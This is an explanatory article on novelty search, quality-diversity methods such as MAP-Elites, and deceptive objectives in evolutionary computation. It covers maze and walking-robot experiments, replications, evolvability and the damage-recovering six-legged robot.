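# Novelty search, quality-diversity and open-endedness as alternatives to fixed objectives

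## What is a fixed objective, and how can it mislead a search?

Novelty search, quality-diversity algorithms and open-endedness research are related approaches to automated search that wholly or partly give up steering by one fixed objective. An objective is a score that measures how good a candidate is, and the search tries to raise it. Novelty search, which the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley first described in 2008, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Quality-diversity algorithms collect many candidates that behave differently, each as good as possible for its kind. Open-endedness research looks for processes that produce new and interesting things without end. Much of this work comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science whose search methods are based on biological evolution.

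### Evolutionary search in outline

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly selects and alters them. In the simplest version, the genetic algorithm, each candidate is a string of bits. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) describes the process roughly as follows. The program generates the first strings at random and evaluates each one by computing a number for it. It makes extra copies of the strings with high numbers and deletes those with low numbers (selection). Then it alters the copies (variation), either by mutation, which flips single bits, or by crossover, which exchanges pieces between two parents. The altered strings form the next generation, and the program repeats the process from the evaluation step.

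The string can represent almost anything. If it encodes the connections of a neural network that steers a robot, evaluating it means running the robot, usually in simulation, and measuring what the robot does.

Researchers call a candidate solution's score its fitness, and they usually state a goal by writing a fitness function, the rule for computing that score. Someone who wants a robot to cross a room writes a function that returns a higher value the farther the robot gets, and the algorithm receives no other information about what that person wants. This practice is so common that many people treat evolutionary algorithms simply as function maximizers. De Jong objects in *Genetic Algorithms Are NOT Function Optimizers* that John Holland, who originated the genetic algorithm, set out to design robust adaptive systems.

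### Dead ends close to the goal

The standard example of a misleading objective is a maze that Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, gave to a simulated robot. The robot has a fixed time to get from a starting point to a goal. Six rangefinders measure the distance to nearby walls, four radar sensors indicate the rough direction of the goal, and a neural network turns these readings into steering and driving. The fitness function is

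f = b − d,

where d is the distance between the robot's final position and the goal, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. Without walls in the way this would be an excellent guide, since every bit of progress raises f. But the maze has a cul-de-sac that runs toward the goal and stops short of it. A robot that drives in and sits at the end scores well. To score better, one of its descendants would have to take a detour that leads away from the goal first, and a robot that completes only part of the detour ends up with a lower score than its relatives in the dead end. Selection deletes it. With this fitness function the search almost always failed in the harder of the two mazes that Lehman and Stanley built.

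The end of the cul-de-sac is a local optimum, where no small change to the candidate improves its score, although much better candidates exist elsewhere. An objective is deceptive when following it leads the search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley also use the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around a finger at each end when the wearer pulls. The wearer escapes by pushing the fingers together, which at first seems to make matters worse. A score based on the distance between the fingers would penalize this move, even though it is the only one that works.

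David Goldberg defined deception more narrowly in 1987. Theorists at the time supposed that a genetic algorithm first finds short pieces of string that do well on average and then joins them by crossover. Goldberg called a problem deceptive if the good pieces do not combine into the best string. For example, suppose a four-bit string scores one point for each zero, except that 1111 scores 5. The best string is 1111, followed by 0000 with 4, yet pieces made of zeros do better on average than the matching pieces made of ones. Strings that begin with 0 average 2.5, against about 2.1 for those that begin with 1. Those that begin with 00 average 3, against 2.25 for 11, and those that begin with 000 average 3.5, against 3 for 111. A search that reached 0000 and flipped one bit at a time would have to accept three drops in score, from 4 to 1, before the fourth flip raised it to 5.

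Better algorithms have not eliminated deceptive problems. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (Coiffard, Templier and Cully, 2025) still uses the maze to define the problem. It includes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, among the methods that struggle with it.

### Stepping stones and ambitious goals

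A stepping stone is an intermediate result from which a later success can be reached, whether or not it scores well itself. Lehman and Stanley argue that deception arises because a fitness function typically measures resemblance to the goal, and stepping stones need not resemble it. Their companion chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), traces the mistake to a fallacy that John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century, the assumption that the conditions of a phenomenon will look like the phenomenon. Humans, for example, descend from flatworms but look nothing like them. A more practical example is a two-legged robot learning to walk. Early candidates all fall over, and a score for distance covered favors whichever falls the farthest, even though a long fall is a poor starting point for a gait.

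From this they conclude that, in general, the more ambitious a goal is, the less its objective rewards the steps that lead to it. If the goal is only a change or two away, the candidates just short of it probably look like it, so a measure of resemblance can identify them. But most of the steps toward a goal a thousand changes away look like something else, and nobody can list them in advance. The score then gives information about the last few steps and very little about the rest.

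Lehman and Stanley present this claim as a hypothesis. They cite practitioners' experience that evolutionary algorithms tend to fail on ambitious goals, and they point to processes that have been extremely inventive without a final target, such as natural evolution, mathematics and technology. They also cite Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures and where the ancestors of recognizable images mostly looked like something else. They call this part of the evidence inductive, and natural evolution in particular has no comparison case, since nobody has seen it run with a target.

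Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time. By this definition every hard problem is deceptive, so claiming that ambitious goals are deceptive is close to claiming that hard problems are hard. The chapter then restates the definition as following the objective into local optima. Under this second definition, the claim about ambitious goals helps explain why the search fails, and it could turn out to be false.

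### Earlier remedies

Researchers had known about local optima for decades and had many ways of dealing with them, including methods that keep the population varied. Fitness sharing, for example, makes similar candidates compete with each other, which gives an advantage to candidates that differ from the rest. Lehman and Stanley object that fitness still guides the search in the end, and that these methods often measure variety in the candidates' genes, which may have little to do with variety in their behavior.

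Another approach is to train candidates on a series of increasingly difficult tasks, each building on the last. This can work, but the experimenter has to know beforehand which tasks will serve as stepping stones, and for an ambitious goal those are unknown. A third approach is to score candidates on several objectives at once, so that a search stuck on one might still advance on another. But each of those objectives can also be deceptive, and splitting up a problem sometimes makes it harder.

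Lehman and Stanley also discuss other techniques, including simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change for the worse, and coevolution, in which candidates are scored by competing against each other. They conclude that these methods explore more widely or get more information from an imperfect score, but that the score may still point the wrong way. They leave open whether any method that relies solely on a sufficiently uninformative objective can succeed.

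The verdict now looks too pessimistic, at least about using several objectives. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) tried the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. The problem is deceptive because a tour that misses one square scores almost perfectly but may still have to be rebuilt almost completely. They divided the board into regions and treated the number of squares visited in each region as a separate objective. They chose parents by lexicase selection, which puts the objectives in random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first, then keeps the best of those on the next, and so on. A candidate with a mediocre total can therefore become a parent if it does unusually well in one region. With 16 or 64 objectives, the method found longer tours than MAP-Elites, a widely used quality-diversity algorithm,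 and it also solved a deceptive maze faster.

The total score can therefore mislead a search even when its parts contain the information the search needs. It is less clear that this information comes from the original objective, because the parts are made by dividing up the board or the maze, which adds information about where each candidate went that the total leaves out.

### Is deception the main difficulty?

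Some researchers thought the field overemphasized deception. Forrest and Mitchell examined a set of mathematical functions on which genetic algorithms had done strikingly badly, worse than simple hillclimbing, which changes one candidate a little at a time and keeps improvements. They traced the failure mainly to the way the parts of each function overlapped, and to short pieces of string that carried no useful information, as opposed to false information. They also noted that genetic algorithms easily solve some deceptive problems, such as those that are only slightly deceptive.

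In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (1992), Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed functions that explicitly reward stepping stones. One scores a 64-bit string, giving points for each of eight blocks of eight ones, more when neighboring blocks are both complete, more again for each complete half, and the most for the whole string. None of these rewards leads the search away from the best solution. Functions of this type can still be quite difficult for a genetic algorithm, and deleting some of the intermediate rewards can make them harder. In *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms* (1995), Jones and Forrest proposed a direct measure of how closely fitness tracks distance to the best solution, which correctly distinguished easy deceptive problems from difficult non-deceptive ones.

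Lehman and Stanley reply that the objective is also to blame for a rugged or flat fitness landscape, because it creates the landscape. In this picture, each candidate is a place and its fitness is the height. Their reply is fair, but it stretches "deception" to cover scores that are merely uninformative, and some failures have other causes. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) reports on searches that evolve a robot's body together with its controller. Their best robots could end up with bodies that were not even local optima. The search had missed slightly different bodies that would have done better, so getting stuck at a local optimum cannot explain the failure. MAP-Elites kept a greater variety of bodies, but its best robot was no better than that of one of the other algorithms.

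Sometimes a search fails because of the space it explores. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) tested quality-diversity methods that search directly over neural network parameters, and found that the performance of every one collapsed to near zero on tasks with rare or deceptive rewards. They argue that random changes to a network's weights almost never produce behavior that earns any reward. Deception is therefore one of several causes of failure, and a method that overcomes it may not fix the others.

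### Two reasons to give up an objective

The goals discussed so far can all be written down. In the maze, the goal guides the search badly but still works well as a test of success. Anyone can tell whether the robot has reached the end, and Lehman and Stanley's program checks every candidate for this to know when to stop.

People also drop objectives because they cannot write them down. No formula captures novelty, usefulness or good design. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) describes a milder form of this difficulty in engineering. A simple cost function rarely captures the real problem, so engineers run the optimizer, dislike the result, add a term and run it again. Even then they seldom build the winning design. They use the optimizer early on, to see what options exist. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues would rather give them a large collection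 of good and different designs, from which they can choose by looks, ease of manufacture or anything else the formula left out.

A solved maze is evidence that an objective can mislead a search and that another kind of search can avoid the problem, but not that such a search will find good designs where nobody can define "good". In that case, the experimenter has no defined goal to check for and must judge the results some other way.

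### What a candidate is and what it does

Both reasons lead to the idea of rewarding difference, which requires a definition of "different". Comparing candidates by their code, meaning their bits or network weights, works badly because two networks with quite different weights can drive a robot into the same corner, and a small change to one weight can send it the other way. *Behavioral diversity measures for Evolutionary Robotics* therefore separates three spaces: the genotypes that the algorithm explores, the controllers and bodies that the genotypes encode, and the behaviors. Rewarding difference in behavior seems to help. *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* compared the main published ways of doing so on three tasks, with two kinds of genotype, and found substantial improvements regardless of task or genotype.

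A program can measure such differences with a behavior descriptor, a list of numbers that summarizes what a candidate does. Evaluating a candidate x then gives a single fitness value f(x) and a descriptor b(x) of d numbers. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues explain that the descriptor captures how a candidate solves the problem, while the fitness measures how well. For a walking robot, the descriptor might record the pattern in which its feet touch the ground, an example from Bendib and colleagues. For a mechanical part, it might record volume or curvature.

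The behavior space is the space of all possible descriptor values, and the difference between two candidates is the distance between their points. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) stresses that diversity here refers to the behavior space, not the solution space. In general, the program has to run a candidate to find its position in the behavior space, so it cannot directly construct one that will fall in an empty region.

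In the maze, Lehman and Stanley described a robot's behavior by the two coordinates of its final position. Robots that finish in the same corner count as nearly identical even if they took different routes, while a robot that never leaves the start counts as very different from one that reaches the goal. The user picks these dimensions of interest, as *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) states, and the mathematics does not dictate the choice. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure of difference, like a fitness function, must fit the task. Coiffard and colleagues observe that foot contacts work well for walking, but that choosing which features of behavior to record is much harder for a robot that has to handle objects.

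## How does novelty search work, and what did it find?

Novelty search replaces the fitness function of an evolutionary algorithm with a novelty score, so distance from the goal does not affect selection. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) describes novelty as a proxy for stepping stones. The search rewards every result that is different enough and builds on it. In a maze, for example, the first robots drive into a wall and stop. A robot earns a high novelty score for hitting a wall that no robot has hit before, however far that wall is from the goal. Once robots have hit all the walls within easy reach, a robot can only score well by avoiding them.

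### The algorithm step by step

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, use one of the simplest versions. It starts with a random population and an empty archive, and each generation goes as follows:

1. The program creates offspring by mutating members of the population.
2. It runs every candidate and records its behavior descriptor, for example a robot's final position.
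3. It gives each parent and each offspring a novelty score, which is the candidate's average distance in behavior space to its k nearest neighbors. These neighbors can come from the population, the offspring or the archive.
4. It copies some of the offspring into the archive.
5. It keeps the candidates with the highest novelty scores as the next population.

In symbols, the novelty score of a candidate x is

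ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbor of x, and dist is the distance between two candidates' descriptors. A high value means that few candidates have visited that part of the behavior space. The experimenter chooses k, and most studies use 15. Lehman and Stanley printed the sum with i starting at 0, which would add one neighbor too many, and later papers start at 1. The formula has otherwise lasted. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) still uses it, in this case to produce varied artificial fitness landscapes.

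Versions of novelty search differ in how they fill the archive. Lehman and Stanley add a candidate if its novelty score is above a threshold. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) explains that the original program raised this threshold when too many candidates got in and lowered it when none did. Other versions add the few most novel candidates of each generation, or a few chosen at random.

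### A worked example

Suppose k is 2, dist is straight-line distance, and the archive holds four end points: (1,1), (2,1), (2,2) and (9,1). The goal is at (1,3).

Candidate A ends at (1,2). Its two nearest neighbors, (1,1) and (2,2), are both at distance 1, so its novelty score is 1.00. Candidate B ends at (8,8). Its two nearest neighbors are (9,1), about 7.07 away, and (2,2), about 8.49 away, so it scores about 7.78. A and B could also count as each other's neighbors, but at 9.22 apart they are too far away to affect either score.

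A search that follows the objective would select A, which is 1 unit from the goal, over B, which is 8.60 units away. Novelty search selects B. B may be the better starting point if a wall separates A from the goal, but otherwise selecting it wastes time.

The scores also change as the search goes on. Suppose B enters the archive and a later robot ends at (8,7). Measured against the archive, that robot scores about 3.54. Without B in the archive, it would have scored about 6.95.

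### The mazes and the walking robot

For their 2011 experiments, Lehman and Stanley used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and adds nodes and connections as they evolve. They kept all other settings the same and compared three scores for selection: closeness to the goal, novelty of the robot's final position, and a random number. In the mazes, they did 40 runs with each score and counted a robot as a solution if it finished within five units of the goal.

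The medium maze has dead ends near the goal, but a robot partway along a winding path can score higher than one in a dead end. Fitness-based search and novelty search both solved the maze in every run. Novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, and fitness-based search needed 56,334. These numbers varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 20,447 and 48,705 respectively. Random selection succeeded in 21 of 40 runs, so the objective was of some use in this maze.

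Novelty search solved the hard maze, which has a long detour, in 39 of 40 runs, taking 35,109 evaluations on average. Fitness-based search solved it in 3 of 40 runs (a later passage of the same paper gives 4), no better than random selection, which solved it in 4.

The other experiment used a two-legged robot in a three-dimensional physics simulation. The neural network controlling it had only two inputs, which indicated whether each foot was touching the ground. The robot had 15 simulated seconds to walk, and the trial ended early if it fell. Its fitness was the square of the distance it covered. Its descriptor recorded the horizontal position of its center of mass once a second, so two gaits that reached the same place in different ways counted as different.

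Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 meters for those from fitness-based search. The best gaits covered 13.7 and 6.8 meters, respectively. Novelty search found a rhythmic gait in 80 percent of its runs, whereas more than 40 percent of the fitness-based runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

This result is less clear-cut than the one from the hard maze because the descriptor contained information about timing that the fitness function lacked. Lehman and Stanley reply that a fitness function could not have used this information without favoring a particular style of walking. They also left out the usual aids, such as enforced symmetry or a fixed rhythm, to make the task as hard as possible. Novelty search beat a score based only on distance, but it might not have beaten a carefully engineered objective.

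### Replications

Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze results in *Novelty-based Multiobjectivization*. Unlike NEAT, his algorithm had no mechanism for keeping the networks genetically varied. It also started with random networks instead of minimal ones. Novelty search has also done better than objective-based search at evolving computer programs instead of neural networks, in a variant of the maze and in a standard test where a simulated ant follows a trail of food.

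In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), Herel, Zogatova and colleagues repeated the comparison with fixed-size networks, changing their weights by adding random noise. In the medium maze, novelty search took 10.4 generations on average, compared with 17.6 for fitness-based search. In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 23 of 50 runs and fitness-based search in none. Novelty search again outperformed fitness-based search, but it was much less reliable than in 2011.

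Herel and colleagues also tried scattering "sugars" at random over the maze and giving each one only to the first robot that reached it. This method doesn't measure novelty, so it needs no archive or nearest neighbors, and it solved the hard maze in 35 of 50 runs. The benefit therefore seems to come more from rewarding robots for reaching new places than from the exact formula.

When the objective is a good guide, novelty search's advantage shrinks or disappears. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a task in which a group of robots had to gather, and the fitness function turned out not to be deceptive. Novelty search was ahead in the early generations, but with its better descriptors it only matched the best scores of fitness-based evolution, and with another descriptor it fell short of them. Earlier studies had found that it did worse than fitness-based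 evolution on such tasks.

Much of the evidence comes from mazes. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) still uses deceptive mazes as a representative benchmark, but searches two at once that differ in starting point, target or layout. Gomes and colleagues say that most conclusions from mazes carry over to more complex and realistic tasks. But mazes are unusually well suited to novelty search because their behavior space is small and bounded by walls.

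### Why the search does not have to try everything

Novelty search did much better than the runs with random selection, so it does not simply wander at random. Lehman and Stanley point out that it also doesn't have to try every network, because it only has to explore different behaviors. There are infinitely many possible networks, since NEAT can always add another connection, but huge numbers of them drive the robot to the same spot and therefore count as one behavior. Walls and the laws of physics limit how many different behaviors are possible. The argument depends on these limits, and novelty search usually failed when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls. They also doubt that it would work directly for pattern classification, where nothing comparable restricts what a candidate can do.

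They also give the archive some of the credit. A random walk often revisits the same places. In novelty search, a candidate that returns to a familiar region scores low because the archive still contains earlier candidates from that region.

Later results suggest that the archive is less important than it sounds. Lehman and Stanley limited it to 250 entries, overwriting the oldest, and the search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. Gomes and colleagues tested different archives and values of k in six mazes, with 30 runs per maze for each combination. Archives filled at random generally worked better than archives of the most novel candidates. Even with no archive, a low k of 5 gave a success rate not significantly different from the best results with an archive. The worst combination was no archive and a k of 199, which compares each candidate with all the others in the population of 200.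 A likely reason is that averaging over the whole population mostly rewards candidates at the edges of the behavior space and does little to reward those that fill a gap in the middle.

Lehman and Stanley also argue that novelty search proceeds roughly from simple behaviors to complex ones. NEAT starts with small networks, which can only produce fairly simple behaviors. Once these are no longer new, a candidate needs a more complex network to do something different. In line with this, novelty search found smaller networks than fitness-based search did. Its solutions to the medium maze averaged about 25 connections, compared with 67, and the networks controlling its walking robots averaged about 88, compared with 273.

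But growing networks are not essential, at least in mazes. Herel and colleagues succeeded without them, and Gomes and colleagues found no significant difference between NEAT and a plain genetic algorithm with a fixed network when each used its best mutation rate. The best supported of these explanations is therefore that countless networks collapse into a limited number of behaviors, though how much they collapse depends on the descriptor.

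### Combining novelty with fitness

Novelty search doesn't reward improving a solution it has already found. For example, if the descriptor is a robot's final position, taking a faster route to the goal doesn't count as new. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge this and suggest passing the most promising results to an ordinary optimizer, or rewarding novelty and fitness at the same time. They also warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than objective-based search. They claim that objectives are only one of many kinds of information a search can use.

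*Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) reviews several ways to combine novelty and fitness. The simplest is a weighted sum of the two scores. Another uses novelty search to create a varied pool of candidates, then switches to fitness. Novelty can also remain the main score while candidates compete on fitness only with similar ones, an idea that leads to quality-diversity algorithms.

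Multi-objective methods keep novelty and fitness as two separate scores. One candidate beats another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. In the worked example, A has the higher fitness and B has the higher novelty, so neither beats the other and both can survive. Mouret found that this method refined the robots' behavior better than novelty search alone and took about as many iterations to find a solution. In *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics*, Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux also found that multi-objective methods were the most efficient of those they compared.

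Gomes and colleagues got a stronger result in their six mazes. Both the multi-objective method and an equally weighted sum of novelty and fitness solved the mazes significantly more often than novelty search did. The multi-objective method also explored the behavior space almost as evenly as pure novelty search. The sum had little advantage over novelty alone when novelty made up 75 percent of the weight.

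They also tested a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts. Candidates with below-median fitness received a novelty score of zero. Compared with pure novelty search, this improved results in the less deceptive mazes but worsened them in the highly deceptive ones, presumably because it discarded robots that had started on the necessary detour.

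These results weaken the case for abandoning the objective completely. In one of the six mazes, about 85 percent of the space was irrelevant to reaching the goal, and a search that ignores the goal can spend a lot of time in such areas. Across the six mazes, distance to the goal was useful as long as it was not the only criterion for which candidates survived.

### Does novelty search favor candidates with varied offspring?

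Novelty search may also affect a population's evolvability, or how easily it can change. Biologists and computer scientists define the term in several ways. Doncieux and colleagues use it to mean a candidate's ability to produce offspring with many different behaviors, spread evenly over the possible behaviors.

Two candidates can behave identically and still differ in evolvability. One of the paper's test problems makes this easy to see. A candidate has two genes, x₁ and x₂, each between −5 and 5, and its behavior is a single number:

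behavior = −5 · sin(2πx₁ / (11 − 1.8x₂)).

If x₂ is 5, the sine wave repeats every 2 units of x₁, so a mutation that changes x₁ by 1 can move the behavior from −5 to 5. If x₂ is −5, the wave repeats every 20 units, and the same mutation moves the behavior by at most about 1.6. A candidate with x₂ = 5 and one with x₂ = −5 can have the same behavior, but the offspring of the first will vary much more.

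Novelty search can be expected to favor candidates whose offspring land far away in the behavior space, because novelty scores fall where many candidates gather and the next high score has to come from somewhere else. Earlier work had found a similar effect in behavior spaces without boundaries, where evolvable candidates are more likely to reach empty regions. Doncieux and colleagues wanted to know whether the effect lasts in a bounded space after the population has reached the boundaries.

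Besides the sine problem, the researchers used the hard maze and a simulated robotic arm that pushes a ball. For these two tasks, they divided the behavior space into 2,500 cells and generated 5,000 mutated offspring from each candidate, purely for measurement. They calculated what share of the cells the offspring reached and how evenly the offspring were distributed. Both measures rose and stayed high throughout the 1,000 generations with novelty search, but fluctuated at lower levels with fitness-based or random selection. The researchers also tried rewarding candidates for getting as far outside the explored region as possible. This sometimes increased evolvability at first, but evolvability fell once the population reached the boundary, where candidates whose offspring stayed there had an advantage.

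In another test, they stopped novelty search partway, saved the archive and the population, and continued with new random candidates. Evolvability dropped sharply. It soon recovered if the program kept updating the set it compared candidates with, but it stayed low if the program compared new candidates only with the saved set. With a frozen comparison set, each point in the behavior space has a permanent novelty score, so novelty in effect becomes a fixed objective.

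Other studies found less evolvability with novelty search than with fitness, including one by Lehman and Stanley on two-legged walking. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that this happens when behaviors are fragile. If most mutations make a walking robot fall over, a good walker needs time to produce working offspring. A fitness-based search can keep it for many generations, but novelty search soon replaces it. They also note that a maze study that contradicted their result had a population of only 25, which may have been too small. They did not test these explanations, so the word "inevitable" in their title is too strong. The effect is well supported in the tasks they tried, but it may not occur where mutated offspring rarely work.

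## How do MAP-Elites and other quality-diversity methods bring quality back?

A multi-objective method that scores both novelty and fitness still compares each candidate's fitness with that of all the others. This suits a task with one goal, such as reaching the end of a maze. It works less well for finding many kinds of candidates, because some kinds can never score as high as others. Quality-diversity methods keep the fitness score but compare each candidate only with similar ones.

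### Competing only with neighbors

In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) developed this idea for virtual creatures, which are simulated jointed bodies controlled by neural networks. A cheetah's body allows faster travel than an ant's, so if the two compete on speed, the ant loses even if it is extremely fast for an ant.

Novelty search with local competition adds very little to novelty search. The program already finds a candidate's nearest neighbors to calculate its novelty score, and now it also counts how many of them have lower fitness. This experiment used 15 neighbors, so the local competition score runs from 0 to 15. A slow creature that beats 14 of its neighbors scores 14, while a much faster creature that beats only 3 of its own scores 3. A multi-objective algorithm then selects for novelty and local competition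 as separate scores.

The descriptor consisted of a creature's height, mass and number of active joints. Researchers often say "behavior descriptor" even when the numbers describe a body. Fitness measured how far the creature traveled. Lehman and Stanley compared four setups: fitness alone, novelty alone, novelty with global competition, and novelty with local competition. They ran each setup 15 times, with 1,000 creatures and 500 generations per run.

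Novelty alone typically produced a wide range of bodies that could not move effectively. A maze robot had to drive to a new place to count as new, which took some skill, but a creature needed only a new combination of height, mass and joints. Novelty with global competition found the fittest single creature, but its runs generally converged on one body plan. Local competition covered the space of bodies about as well as novelty alone and was best at finding good creatures for each kind of body. A typical run ended with one-legged hoppers, worm-like crawlers and four-legged walkers in the same population. Its top score was lower than that of global competition, but not significantly different from that of fitness alone.

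### MAP-Elites step by step

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replaced the shifting neighborhoods with fixed cells. Their algorithm is called MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. (A phenotype is the body or behavior that a genotype produces.)

The user first chooses a fitness function and a descriptor, then divides each dimension of the descriptor into intervals. The combinations of intervals are the cells. For a robot, fitness might be speed, and the dimensions might be height, weight and energy use. The program then looks for the fastest robot that is tall, heavy and efficient, the fastest that is tall, heavy and inefficient, and so on. It proceeds as follows:

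1. It generates some random candidates, evaluates them and puts each in the cell that matches its descriptor. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps only the best.
2. It picks one of the stored elites at random, giving each the same chance.
3. It makes a copy and varies it by mutation, crossover or both.
4. It runs the new candidate and records its fitness and its descriptor.
5. If the matching cell is empty, it stores the candidate there. If the cell is occupied, the candidate replaces the elite only if its fitness is higher. Otherwise the program discards it.
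6. It returns to step 2 until it has used up its budget.

The new candidate may belong in a different cell from its parent.

MAP-Elites therefore keeps the objective and applies it separately in every cell. As *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* writes it, the task for each cell c is to

maximize f(x), subject to b(x) being in c,

where f(x) and b(x) are again the candidate's fitness and descriptor. What disappears is the comparison between cells. A mediocre elite in an unpromising cell has the same chance of becoming a parent as the best candidate in the archive.

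Fixed cells also make the search easier to understand. In local competition, a candidate's nearest neighbors may be quite unlike it early in a run, when the archive is nearly empty. Local scores are also still compared across the whole population. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2017) chose MAP-Elites in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* partly because the niches in local competition are uneven and vary from run to run.

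The disadvantage is that somebody has to choose the cells beforehand, but Mouret and Clune give an example of why a user might want this control. Clune and others had evolved soft robots from four materials, and the search rarely used the stiff one that resembled bone. They could have added a reward for bone to the fitness function, but nobody knew the right amount of bone, and evolution might have used too much. With the share of bone as a dimension, MAP-Elites can look for the best robot for each share of bone.

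The finished archive also shows how features relate to performance. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, an overview from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, notes that a feature may turn out not to affect the score, or may have to stay below some threshold. It also lists Google's AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs, among the later systems that use MAP-Elites.

### An example with nine cells

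Suppose a descriptor has two dimensions with three intervals each, which makes nine cells. Two of them hold elites, with fitness 5 and 3, and the other seven are empty. Three new candidates arrive:

| Fitness of the newcomer | Its cell | Result | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 2/9 | 8 |
| 4 | Holds the 5 | Rejected | 2/9 | 8 |
| 6 | Holds the 3 | Replaces the 3 | 2/9 | 11 |
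| 1 | Empty | Kept | 3/9 | 12 |

Coverage is the share of cells that are filled, and the QD-score is the sum of the elites' fitness values, here 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. The program rejected a 4 and kept a 1. An algorithm that kept the three fittest candidates overall would have the 6, the 5 and the 4, which occupy only two cells.

The QD-score combines variety and quality, but doesn't show how much each contributes. Three elites with fitness 4 would also add up to 12. The score also depends on arbitrary constants in the fitness function. Adding 10 to every candidate's fitness would not change which candidate wins each cell, but would make filling an empty cell count for much more. The maze's fitness function, f = b − d, includes such a constant, b.

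Definitions of coverage also differ. Bendib and colleagues divide the number of filled cells by the total number of cells, whereas Mouret and Clune divide it by the number that can be filled, because some combinations of height and weight may be physically impossible for a robot.

### Why cells can help each other

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on a neural network that had to decide whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a certain kind of pattern. The map's two dimensions were the network's total connection cost and its modularity (how far it splits into separate parts). They ran MAP-Elites, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling 20 times each. MAP-Elites did significantly better on every measure, including the fitness of the single best network, which was the only thing the ordinary algorithm was designed to improve.

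Mouret and Clune suspect that the ordinary algorithm got stuck because the problem is deceptive. When they traced the ancestry of four elites, they found that the lineages often passed through distant parts of the map. An elite in one cell can be a stepping stone to a better elite in another. They also cite an experiment by Nguyen and others in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches did.

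Mouret and Clune released these results in an early draft and said they would redo every experiment before the final version. They also could not explain why random sampling filled more cells than local competition did.

### A robot that recovers from damage

The best-known application is a six-legged robot that learns to walk again after being damaged. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted the robot to recover without diagnosing the damage or relying on a ready-made plan for each type. They gave it a large map of different gaits so that some would probably still work.

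The robot has 18 motors, and 36 parameters determine how its legs move. The descriptor contains six numbers, each the proportion of time that one leg's foot touches the ground. The researchers rounded each number to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Fitness was the distance that a simulated, undamaged robot walked in five seconds. MAP-Elites evaluated 40 million gaits, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, and the finished maps contained about 13,000 gaits each.

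Random sampling produced a much worse map. After 20 million evaluations, it had filled about 55 percent of the cells, with gaits that averaged 0.06 meters per second. MAP-Elites had filled about 83 percent, with gaits that averaged 0.22 meters per second.

One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. The team thought it could not be filled, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field. But MAP-Elites found a gait in which the simulated robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows with its feet in the air. The descriptor recorded only foot contact, so the elbows did not count, and it skipped the first few tenths of a second, before the robot had turned over. There would have been no reason to keep this gait in a search for the single fastest one, but MAP-Elites kept it because it was the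 fastest in its cell.

After an injury, the robot has to find out which gaits still work. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of uncertainty for every gait in the map. The predictions start out equal to the speeds from the simulation. The robot then tries the gait x with the highest value of

μ(x) + κσ(x),

where μ(x) is the predicted speed, σ(x) is the uncertainty, and κ determines how much the robot favors uncertain gaits. The researchers set κ to only 0.05, since MAP-Elites had already done most of the exploring.

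Suppose the simulation predicted 0.3 meters per second for a gait and the robot manages only 0.05. The program lowers its prediction for that gait and, by smaller amounts, for gaits with similar foot contacts. One test noticeably changes the predictions for about 10 percent of the map. When a gait that depends heavily on a broken leg fails, the program therefore also lowers its predictions for many other gaits that depend on that leg. The robot stops testing once it finds a gait whose speed is at least 90 percent of the highest speed still predicted anywhere in the map.

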